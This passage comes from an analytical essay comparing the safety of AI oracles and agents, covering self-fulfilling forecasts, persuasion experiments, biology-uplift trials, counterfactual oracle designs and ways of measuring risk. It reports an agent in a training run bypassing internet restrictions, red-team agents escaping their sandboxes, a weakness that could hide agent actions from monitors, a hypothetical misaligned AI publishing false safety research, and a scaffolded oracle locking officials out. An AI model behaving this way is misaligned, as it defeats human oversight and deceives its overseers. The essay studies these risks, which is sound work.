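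Training an oracle to maximise its score makes this worse. If it announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and its expected quadratic score is 0.892. Its best reassuring forecast, a chance of roughly 3%, would score only about 0.844. It would therefore announce the run, even though that forecast is inaccurate and benefits no one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a score that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. But that score penalises errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others, and it still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no score can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is close to a fixed point.

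In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worry that a predictor of this kind would push the world towards states that are easy to predict, and they point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People might refuse to carry out a plan with a terrible forecast, but their refusal would only favour forecasts that look good to them. It also wouldn't stop the bank run, because each depositor who expects one is better off withdrawing first.

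A system trained only on fixed records gets no reward for influencing the world in this way, but it still has to answer the question about the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that treat f(x) as given while adjusting x, so that the system has no incentive to prefer one fixed point over another. The fixed point it reaches then depends on where it started, as with the newspaper's corrections. In the Scientist AI design, according to Bengio and colleagues, the surrounding code would choose between self-fulfilling answers using explicit criteria that people can audit. The designers would still have to make some value judgements, such as writing into those criteria that a solvent bank is better than a failed one.

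*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the oracle return a set of answers instead of picking one. For the bank, an even-handed set would have to include 10%, 60% and 90%. That answer would be honest but not much use to a depositor.

Most forecasts influence events too little for this to matter. A forecast could cause an existential catastrophe only if the event were enormous and very sensitive to what people expect, such as a nuclear war between two governments that each ask an oracle whether the other is about to strike. The governments could reduce the danger by asking what would follow from each of their own options instead of asking for a single probability of war.

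### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

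The AI systems beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They picked the policy proposals themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

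In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, since whether they thought the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

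Most of the effect faded. When the researchers questioned the participants again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

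The researchers instructed the AI to persuade in every one of these conversations, so the experiments measure its ability to persuade. They give no evidence that an oracle that wasn't trying to persuade would push its readers towards anything. They do suggest that readers would be poor at catching such an oracle's mistakes, because a long, confident answer can persuade people whether or not it is true.

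The results are more worrying if an oracle has hidden goals, because it might use the same ability on its operators. The fading of the effect would then offer little protection, since an operator has to connect the system to a network only once. But the experiments didn't test anything like getting a trained operator to break a safety rule, which is much harder than raising a stranger's support for a policy by 13 points.

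### Help for someone who means harm

An oracle can also help a user do something terrible by answering honestly. Biological weapons are the usual example, because a small group might release a disease that spreads worldwide.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers turned off the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, and randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants did all the laboratory work by hand, so the trial comes close to directly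 testing how an oracle could be misused.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. There were some signs of a benefit. The clearest difference was in the task of growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they couldn't rule out that it had no benefit.

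Beginners gained more from AI on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but made no clear difference on a long-form virology test. Hands-on skill may explain part of the contrast, since participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

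A superhuman oracle would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones, so its main result is weak evidence about the systems that worry people most. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge could gain more from a good answer. Everyone in the trial had already agreed to take part, so it couldn't show whether AI advice would lead more people to attempt something they would otherwise have thought impossible.

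An oracle's owners can refuse dangerous questions, and a guardrail can withhold dangerous answers. Neither helps if the owners intend harm, or if somebody steals the model and removes the controls.

### Predicting a dangerous author

People often get useful work from a language model by giving it the start of a document and having it predict the rest. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an accurate predictor has to estimate who would have written such a document. They noted that the most likely author may be a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests.

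Suppose a researcher asks a predictive model for a paper, dated one year from now, that completely solves the problem of making AI safe. To use invented figures, the model might assign a 1 in 10,000 chance that humans write such a paper by then. It might also assign a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned superhuman AI exists by then, and a 50% chance that such an AI would publish a false solution to mislead people. The AI's paper then has a 5 in 10,000 chance, against 1 in 10,000 for the humans' paper, so the predicted author is the AI about 83% of the time. If the researcher instead asks for a modest paper that humans have a 50% chance of writing, and the other figures stay the same, the AI's share falls to about 0.1%. The risk of getting a deceptive paper therefore grows as the researcher asks for more impressive work.

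The same reasoning applies to chess. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was probably played by exceptional humans, while one in 2022 was almost certainly played by computers. They also had an early language model, GPT-3.5, write an article about the future of AI, and it ended the article with a statement that an AI had written it. The model's later training may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI, so this is only weak evidence that it had inferred the author was one.

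This could go wrong even if the oracle has no goals, because it could honestly predict a harmful text, as an honest historian could reconstruct a forger's next letter. The model doesn't need to be superhuman either, since a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would also give bad advice. But a weaker model would produce only a rough guess at what such an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues assume that reading the guess would always be fatal, which is a cautious assumption for planning but probably far too pessimistic for weaker models.

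The risk grows with each request. If each request has an independent 1% chance of producing a text by a dangerous author, 100 requests have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

One possible remedy is to describe a world where powerful AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories. But an AI that already existed could fake the evidence of the disaster, so the description can't push the risk below the model's estimate of the probability that such an AI exists today. Developers could also train the model only on older text, but that would discard much of what makes it useful. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that asking for documents is safe only up to the level of capability that some conceivable group of humans could reach. An oracle as capable as a superhuman agent would have to exceed that level.

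Users can avoid part of the problem by asking for facts instead of documents. A system that records each text as a claim by its source can estimate whether a proposal would work without writing what the proposal's author would say next. But someone still has to come up with the proposal, and the system has to judge it correctly.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs intended to be safe even if the oracle were superintelligent and trying to escape. In the first, the counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is R = I × S, where S is the score for accuracy and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise.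 Manipulating readers can't raise this reward, because the oracle earns it only when nobody reads the answer.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that an outbreak will overwhelm the hospitals if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast of x makes people more careful and lowers the chance to 0.8 − 0.7x. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is about 47%, which leaves the risk at 47%. The counterfactual oracle answers 80%, the risk if nobody read its answer. People react, and the risk falls to 24%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that a warning should prevent what it predicts, and here the 80% forecast does much more good than the accurate one, even though it turns out to be wrong.

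An oracle that predicts what would happen if its answer stayed hidden is less useful to someone who needs to know what will really happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, where publishing a forecast influenced the profits. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the network's forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts that were kept hidden.

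The design also limits what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. A plan that takes 50 years would not get a score for 50 years. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, but these must be rare for it to be of much use. If 1% stay hidden, 10,000 questions provide 100 scores. When an answer is hidden, the users have to manage without it, because if they asked a second oracle, the first might take that oracle's influence into account.

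The counterfactual oracle removes the reward for manipulation, but it wouldn't stop a system that had learned some other goal in training. It also relies on an automatic scorer that the oracle can't tamper with. Hubinger and colleagues add that other AIs might predict the hidden answer and tell people, so it would still influence the world. The 2021 paper describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so real users would still get every answer.

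### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. Suppose the list names five companies, and the question is which one's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle scores 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if second, and so on down to 0 for last. It can't write a persuasive essay or instructions for a weapon, because the list contains only names.

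People do read this oracle's answers, so it can still make them come true. If the third-best company would rise to first place once investors heard its name, the oracle could name that company and receive full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. They also want its reward to depend only on the current question, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

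The main drawback of limiting an oracle to a list of answers is that it can't suggest anything its users haven't thought of. A health ministry with eight plans could learn which is best, but not that a ninth would save far more people. Longer lists are harder to check. If people trust only lists of 32 answers, they could cover 1,024 possibilities by giving each one a two-part code, then asking one oracle for the first half and a second oracle for the other half. But unless they can check the first half before they see the second, the two oracles could each supply part of a harmful message.

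Allowing short free text instead of a fixed list would remove much of the protection. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI limited to messages of about 55 words still persuaded people as well as coached debaters did.

### Which dangers an agent shares

These dangers reduce the difference in risk between an oracle and an agent only if they are greater for the oracle. Suppose, using invented figures and simply adding the risks, that answers either system could give contribute 8 percentage points of risk, actions only the agent could take contribute 20, and dangers unique to oracles contribute 2. The agent's risk is then 28% and the oracle's is 10%, a gap of 18 points. If the dangers unique to oracles grew to 12 points, the gap would shrink to 8.

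Agents usually make misuse worse, since they can carry out steps that an oracle could only describe. An agent can persuade people with the same text as an oracle, and it can also look for targets and return to them repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. An agent's forecasts can be self-fulfilling, as an oracle's can, and an agent with a stake in a bank's failure could also spread rumours or withdraw money to bring it about. Forecasts would narrow the gap in safety between oracles and agents only if people published an oracle's predictions more widely, or relied on them more, than an agent's.

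The dangerous-author problem is the most likely to be worse for oracles than for agents. Developers can train an agent by rewarding it for successful research, so it doesn't have to infer who would have written the results, although this training may give it goals. A team that avoids such rewards to keep its oracle free of goals may depend more on asking for documents that no human could write. But an agent built by putting the same predictor in a scaffold would also have this problem, and it could carry out the dangerous author's plan before anyone read it.

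## Whether agents would be built anyway

Even if a health ministry relies on a perfectly safe oracle, other developers may go on building agents, and one of those agents could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, including the oracle's users. The oracle could therefore leave the total risk almost unchanged. It lowers that risk only if people use it in place of an agent, or if it makes other people's agents less dangerous.

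Gwern argued in 2016 that people would not settle for tools for long. He thought agents had an economic advantage over tools because they get more done, and were also more intelligent because a system that can act can learn and reason better.

### The price of human approval

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the firm can at most double its speed, which puts it at a severe disadvantage against rivals that have removed the overseer.

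The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose the ministry's system takes nine hours to prepare a plan and an official takes one hour to approve it. Skipping approval saves a tenth of the time. If a new version prepares the plan 100 times faster, in about five and a half minutes, approval takes up 92% of the total time, and skipping it makes the process 12 times as fast.

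The official may also come to contribute only errors. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs suggested moves and people picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Customers also mostly want results rather than advice. For example, a driver with a good route still has to drive. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a person would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called the change the largest single improvement in two years. The new system still only produced a list of videos, so YouTube gained by adding a goal, without adding any new way to act.

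Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Airlines, for example, still put pilots in cockpits, although he doubts that they make flying safer. His argument establishes a constant pressure towards agents, but how widely people adopt them also depends on the strength of obstacles like these.

### Choosing what to compute

Gwern's less obvious argument is that agents are more intelligent than tools. An agent can always match a tool by declining to act, and it does better wherever acting helps. This assumes that it has enough data to learn when not to act. He also counts many things as actions that most people wouldn't, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a question, or which data to learn from.

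Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Each test gives a clear yes or no. If she fixes the doses in advance, she needs about 1,000 tests. If she picks each dose after seeing the last result, she can halve the remaining range every time and finish in 10. The number of tests falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε), where ε is the error she will accept as a fraction of the range.

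Gwern's best-known case is the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and reached superhuman strength only after playing against itself. Self-play let it explore positions that the records didn't contain. Programs that learn only from human games can also play very badly when an opponent tries a line so poor that no person would have played it.

Most of Gwern's examples don't count against oracles. A program that decides how long to think can still be an oracle, because it acts only on its own computation. AlphaGo played itself on a simulated board. In an online discussion, someone who had worked in high-frequency trading similarly objected that picking training examples is very far from full autonomy and that nearly all of Gwern's examples seemed harmless. Bengio and colleagues put any agency that creative work requires into separate code that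 people can audit, and use the Predictor to check what that code does.

An oracle's main disadvantage is that it can't run its own experiments in the world. It can ask people to run them, but then it has to wait for them, so Amdahl's law again limits the overall speedup.

### How the predictions turned out

Gwern was right that AI systems would improve by choosing what to compute. OpenAI (2025) trained its models o3 and o4-mini to think for longer before answering and to decide when to search the web or run code. When it could run code, o4-mini got 99.5% on a 2025 American mathematics competition, counting only first attempts. OpenAI warned readers not to compare this with the scores of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam much easier. The score shows that o4-mini uses tools well, but it doesn't measure how much more intelligent the training made the model.

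Gwern's essay was less accurate about the order of events. He wrote that a tool merely gives its best guess from a fixed set of data. Models that did just that, with a very large set of text, became remarkably general before anyone had made them into good agents. One critic held that prediction from fixed data still accounts for most of what current systems can do. If so, an oracle could be nearly as intelligent as an agent, though slower at getting things done.

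In the 2012 dispute over tool AI, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In an online discussion 11 years later, one participant judged both sides fairly wrong, since AI had become far more general than the supporters of tools expected while remaining extremely non-agentic. Another answered that AI was heading towards agents by default. This participant would admit to having been very wrong if the best systems five years later were still little more than autocomplete and nobody had coordinated to hold them back.

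The five years end in 2028, but the result already looks clear. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that could keep trying to reach an objective over a long period, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met an obstacle. The tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach are also hard to reconcile with a world where AIs are tools by default, although one company's research is weak evidence of how much ordinary work people have handed to agents.

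Karnofsky was right that a very general system could exist without much agency, and that the same software could often run as either a tool or an agent. He seems to have been wrong about which one developers would aim for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial reason as Gwern, that companies are making AIs agentic because their users want it. The page also claims that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, whether or not their engineers want this. That claim is harder to confirm because the companies have been training for agency on purpose.

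### Turning an oracle into an agent

A short program called a scaffold can turn an oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out each answer. By one recollection, it took only a few weeks in 2020 for somebody to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it run by itself.

An oracle that reports only probabilities also needs something to suggest actions. Suppose the ministry's program lists three measures and asks how likely each is to bring new cases below 100 a day within a month. The oracle gives 42% for closing schools, 55% for vaccinating hospital staff first and 20% for doing nothing. The program orders the vaccinations and asks again the next morning. One day the list includes locking officials out of the system so that they can't interrupt the campaign, and the oracle gives that 60%. If this is the highest figure, the program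 locks them out, even though the oracle has no goal and its estimates were honest.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Their guardrail might stop the lockout if the designers had specified it as a harm, but anyone who controls the loop can remove the guardrail.

Making a good agent takes more work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, an agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Developers improve these odds by training models on long tasks, but an oracle's developers would have avoided that training. A stolen or converted oracle may therefore make a weaker agent than a model trained as one, though a superhuman oracle might be reliable enough without the training.

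The oracle might even recommend being turned into an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a request for the best plan invites this answer, because the best plan uses all its owner's resources, including the AI itself. A minister who asks how to contain an outbreak may get the honest reply that the system should run the response. She can exclude such plans when she asks, but she then has to accept a worse plan, which a rival may not do.

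### Using an oracle against other people's agents

An oracle could still reduce the total risk by making agents safer. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Predictor as a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it, just as it checks answers in their own design. This answers much of the economic objection, because companies can keep their agents and the check runs at machine speed. But the guardrail restrains only the agents whose owners install it, and careless owners are the least likely to do so.

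Oracles could also speed up safety research. Karnofsky thought a tool might help so much with Friendly AI that it would make all the earlier theory irrelevant. To show the limits of this, one sceptic imagined an oracle that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do. It would settle many open questions in mathematics, but it isn't obvious how anyone would use it to specify what people value.

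The sceptic has a point about values, but much safety research doesn't require a complete account of them. For example, a team could ask an honest predictor whether a proposed agent would resist being switched off. The answer would help only if the team got it before its rivals released their own agents, and if the rivals took notice of it.

The owners of the first oracle might therefore try to use their lead to change what everyone else does. A government could ask its oracle which treaties its rivals would keep, or how inspectors could detect a secret training run. One participant in an online debate claimed that everyone who had done useful research on oracles took this view. The participant said the question was whether somebody with the only oracle for six months could save the world, and called letting several organisations have one for a significant time "a world-ending failure".

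Any of those organisations could turn its oracle into an agent, and only one has to do so for an agent to exist. If five organisations each independently have a 10% chance of doing so every year, the chance that at least one does within three years is about 79%. A reader of Byrnes's post similarly saw no reason for a world where everybody has a private oracle to last especially long, since an unrestricted agent would essentially always be more capable than a person with an oracle.

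Another participant objected that the published papers, including the one by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, mention no such plan and give the impression that containing the oracle would be enough. The first participant answered that researchers had a reason to keep quiet about the plan, because it sounds like asking the public to let them run the universe. A claim about private opinions is hard to check. "World-ending" also assumes that the converted agent would be fatal and that the other oracles would be no help against it. Even without those assumptions, any safety oracles provide lasts only until an owner turns one into an agent.

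### OpenAI's 11-day pause

In 2026 OpenAI twice restricted its own models' ability to act. OpenAI says it stopped running its frontier models on research computers immediately after the Hugging Face breach, wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It said that meeting the stricter standards had been very costly and had delayed its research.

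The better-known pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from clues, without access to the live internet. It got around the restriction and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

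OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model that already exists. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further. It also gave up training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

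OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after pausing them for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even during the pause, OpenAI relied on agents to test its defences, setting teams of them to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these flaws before resuming training.

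The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it restarted training. On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

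By late November the company was releasing new models again. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. People at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a general halt.

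The episode shows that a leading developer can withdraw its models' tools within days and bear the consequences itself. It gives little reason to hope that companies will choose oracles permanently, since OpenAI always meant to restore tool use once its barriers held. The restriction on internet access outlasted the pause, so developers may be more willing to limit the channels agents can use than to give up agents.

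### Rules that limit autonomy

A company that gives up agents on its own loses business to its rivals, but a rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage. Byrnes wanted to let a general AI do nothing except put pixels on a screen. He would still have allowed narrow robots and automated systems, though he wasn't sure exactly where to draw the line. One reader expected companies to exploit this. A firm that had profited from each upgrade would insist that the next one was still narrow AI, especially if holding back would help a competitor.

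Another reader suggested controlling computer chips instead. Only a few places make the most advanced chips, and large collections of them are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But the reader warned that limiting access could leave a large stock of unused computing power, so AI would advance very suddenly if the limits failed.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a similar concern about oracles themselves. Language models used as tools could accumulate planning ability that makes later agents more dangerous. One response would be to ban agents and promote tools, but the post argues that this probably wouldn't work because researchers love making things. It also considers the opposite policy of speeding up agents and slowing down tools that plan. That would make sense only if agents were inevitable and early ones gave people time to learn from their failures. If a ban could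 delay agents long enough to make them safe, speeding them up would lose that time.

The companies' own proposals at the end of 2026 would still let them build agents, provided the agents passed risk tests and stayed under a limit on intelligence. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also called for a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new round of training and let a regulator ban the release of any model it found too dangerous. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

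## How to measure a small reduction against the total risk

When people call an oracle's safety advantage small, they often mean that it is small compared with the remaining danger. The commenter who thought every option was between 99.6% and 99.9% likely to end in disaster was making this comparison. Whether the comparison is a reason to ignore the advantage depends on how we measure a reduction in risk, and the larger of two reductions by one common measure can be the smaller by another.

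### Points, shares and odds

Suppose the risk of catastrophe falls from p to q. The absolute reduction is p − q, the fall in percentage points. The relative reduction is (p − q)/p, the fall as a share of the original risk. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe, so they rise from (1 − p)/p to (1 − q)/q. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives the factor by which the odds rise.

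Here are the results for a fall from 99.9% to 99.6%, the commenter's two extremes, and for a fall from 10% to 9.7%:

| | 99.9% to 99.6% | 10% to 9.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Relative reduction | about 0.3% | 3% |
| Odds of survival | from 1:999 to 1:249 | from 9:1 to about 9.3:1 |
| Odds multiplied by | about 4 | about 1.03 |
| Chance of survival multiplied by | 4 | about 1.003 |

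The second fall in risk is ten times as large as the first when measured by relative reduction. Measured by the odds, the first is much larger, because it quadruples a tiny chance of survival while the second barely changes a good one. A pessimist can correctly say that the first fall, 0.3 points out of 99.9, is next to nothing, and an enthusiast can correctly say that it makes survival four times as likely.

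In 1,000 copies of the world, three more would survive on average if the risk fell from 99.9% to 99.6% (four instead of one) or from 10% to 9.7% (903 instead of 900). If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points would save about 24 million expected lives (0.003 × 8 billion). This figure is an average over possible outcomes, since in any one world the reduction would save either everyone or no one.

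If survival is equally valuable in both cases, the value of reducing the risk depends on the absolute reduction. When the risk falls from p to q and surviving has value V, the expected gain is V × (p − q), so a given reduction is worth the same whatever the starting risk. A comment on *Existential risk*, a forum post about the philosopher Toby Ord's views, makes a similar point about a single dangerous period followed by lasting safety, where the value of reducing the risk is roughly proportional to the amount removed. If the danger came back every year, the starting risk would matter again, because people who survived one year might die in the next.

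The other two measures are useful for describing a safeguard's effect when the total risk is unknown. A safeguard that stops a tenth of all catastrophes lowers the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk was. But very pessimistic people have to be careful about which measure they use. The claim that an oracle is "twice as safe" as an agent could mean that the oracle halves the risk or that it doubles the odds of survival. If the agent's risk is 10%, the oracle's is 5% on the first reading and about 5.3% on the second, so the ambiguity hardly matters. If the agent's risk is 99.9%, the oracle's is about 50% on the first reading and 99.8% on the second.

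A pessimist who thinks that oracles and agents share most causes of catastrophe can't accept the first reading. Halving a risk of 99.9% would mean that half of all disasters were caused by agency alone.

### Small compared with what

A small reduction in risk shouldn't be ignored just because the total risk is large. Suppose a disease kills 999 of every 1,000 patients, and a free drug would cut the deaths to 996. A hospital should give patients the drug even though nearly all of them will still die. If the drug cost money, the hospital might reasonably refuse to pay for it if the same money would save ten patients in another ward. It would have the same reason to refuse if the disease killed only 100 of every 1,000 patients and the drug cut the deaths to 97, because the drug would still save three lives.

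This is the commenter's point in asking for something radically safer. In the discussion of Fox and Sotala's 2013 post, one participant stated the general rule of reducing the risk as much as possible with the resources available. Following this rule means comparing a reduction in risk with the best other use of the same effort, whatever the total risk.

The total risk limits how much any other project could reduce it. If the risk is 10%, no project can remove more than 10 percentage points, while at 99.9% a project could in principle remove almost 100. Someone who believes the higher figure therefore has more reason to keep looking for a better project. But the possibility of a larger reduction isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it, and people usually become this pessimistic because they think good options are scarce.

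The total also matters when people can decide not to build the system. Another participant in the 2013 discussion, summarising Yudkowsky's position, thought extra defences were irrelevant if a badly designed system would still be too dangerous to build. Suppose building the oracle carries a 99.6% risk, and the world would face a 5% risk if nobody built either the oracle or the agent. Building neither would then be 94.6 percentage points safer than building the oracle. The 0.3-point difference between the oracle and the agent matters only if somebody is going to build one of them anyway.

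Several prominent public estimates are much closer to the 10% example than to the 99.9% one. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

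### Surviving everything else

So far the total risk has been a single number, but several laboratories may build dangerous systems, and people have to survive all of them. If the risks are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances:

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If one laboratory raises its own s₁ by x, the overall chance of survival rises by x × s₂ × … × sₙ, which is the laboratory's gain multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else.

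Suppose a laboratory switches from an agent to an oracle and cuts the risk from its own project from 50% to 45%. The effect on the total depends on everybody else's projects:

| Risk from all other projects | Survival with the agent | Survival with the oracle | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

Some object that "somebody else will build the agent anyway." In this calculation, that possibility cuts the gain to a fifth, but a one-percentage-point reduction in risk still saves 80 million lives in expectation. The gain disappears only if the other projects are certain to be fatal.

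The switch multiplies the chance of survival by 1.1 in both rows. The laboratory can work out that factor without knowing how dangerous its rivals are, which makes it a convenient way to compare projects that face the same outside risks.

Reducing one risk also makes it more worthwhile to reduce the others, so a safety project that seems nearly pointless when other people are reckless becomes more valuable as they grow more careful. Suppose a treaty would raise the chance of surviving the other projects from 20% to 40%. The laboratory's switch alone would raise total survival from 10% to 11%, and the treaty alone would raise it to 20%. Together they would raise it to 22%, so the treaty would double the switch's benefit from 1 point to 2.

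These calculations assume the risks are independent. In general, the probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. *What are the odds?* (2025) applies this rule to a model where catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail. Dependence can change the result a great deal. Suppose two laboratories each carry a 50% risk. If the risks are independent, people survive both 25% of the time, and cutting one laboratory's risk by 5 percentage points raises this to 27.5%.

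But suppose that both laboratories use the same methods, so their systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances. People then survive 50% of the time, and reducing the risk at only one laboratory gains nothing, because whenever that prevents a disaster there, the other laboratory's system kills everyone anyway. If both laboratories adopt the improvement, survival rises to 55%. An oracle design that only one cautious company uses could therefore reduce the total risk by much less than it reduces that company's own risk, and persuading a rival to copy the design could help more than improving it.

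### Dividing a budget between risks

The same multiplication affects how people should spend money on safety. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how best to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. In their model, each risk i has a starting chance of survival sᵢ and an "addressability" aᵢ, the amount by which each unit of money raises that chance. The best division maximises the product of these chances after the money is spent.

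Spending one more unit on risk i multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + aᵢ/sᵢ. The money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival to addressability, sᵢ/aᵢ. Elga and his co-authors call this ratio "complacency", because a high value means that people can afford to worry less about that risk. As money goes to the first risk, its chance of survival rises and so does its ratio. When the ratio reaches that of the next risk, the two should share further money so that their ratios stay equal, and so on until the budget runs out. If k risks receive money, T is the budget, cᵢ is the starting ratio of risk i and c̄ is the average starting ratio of the funded risks, then risk i should get

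vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

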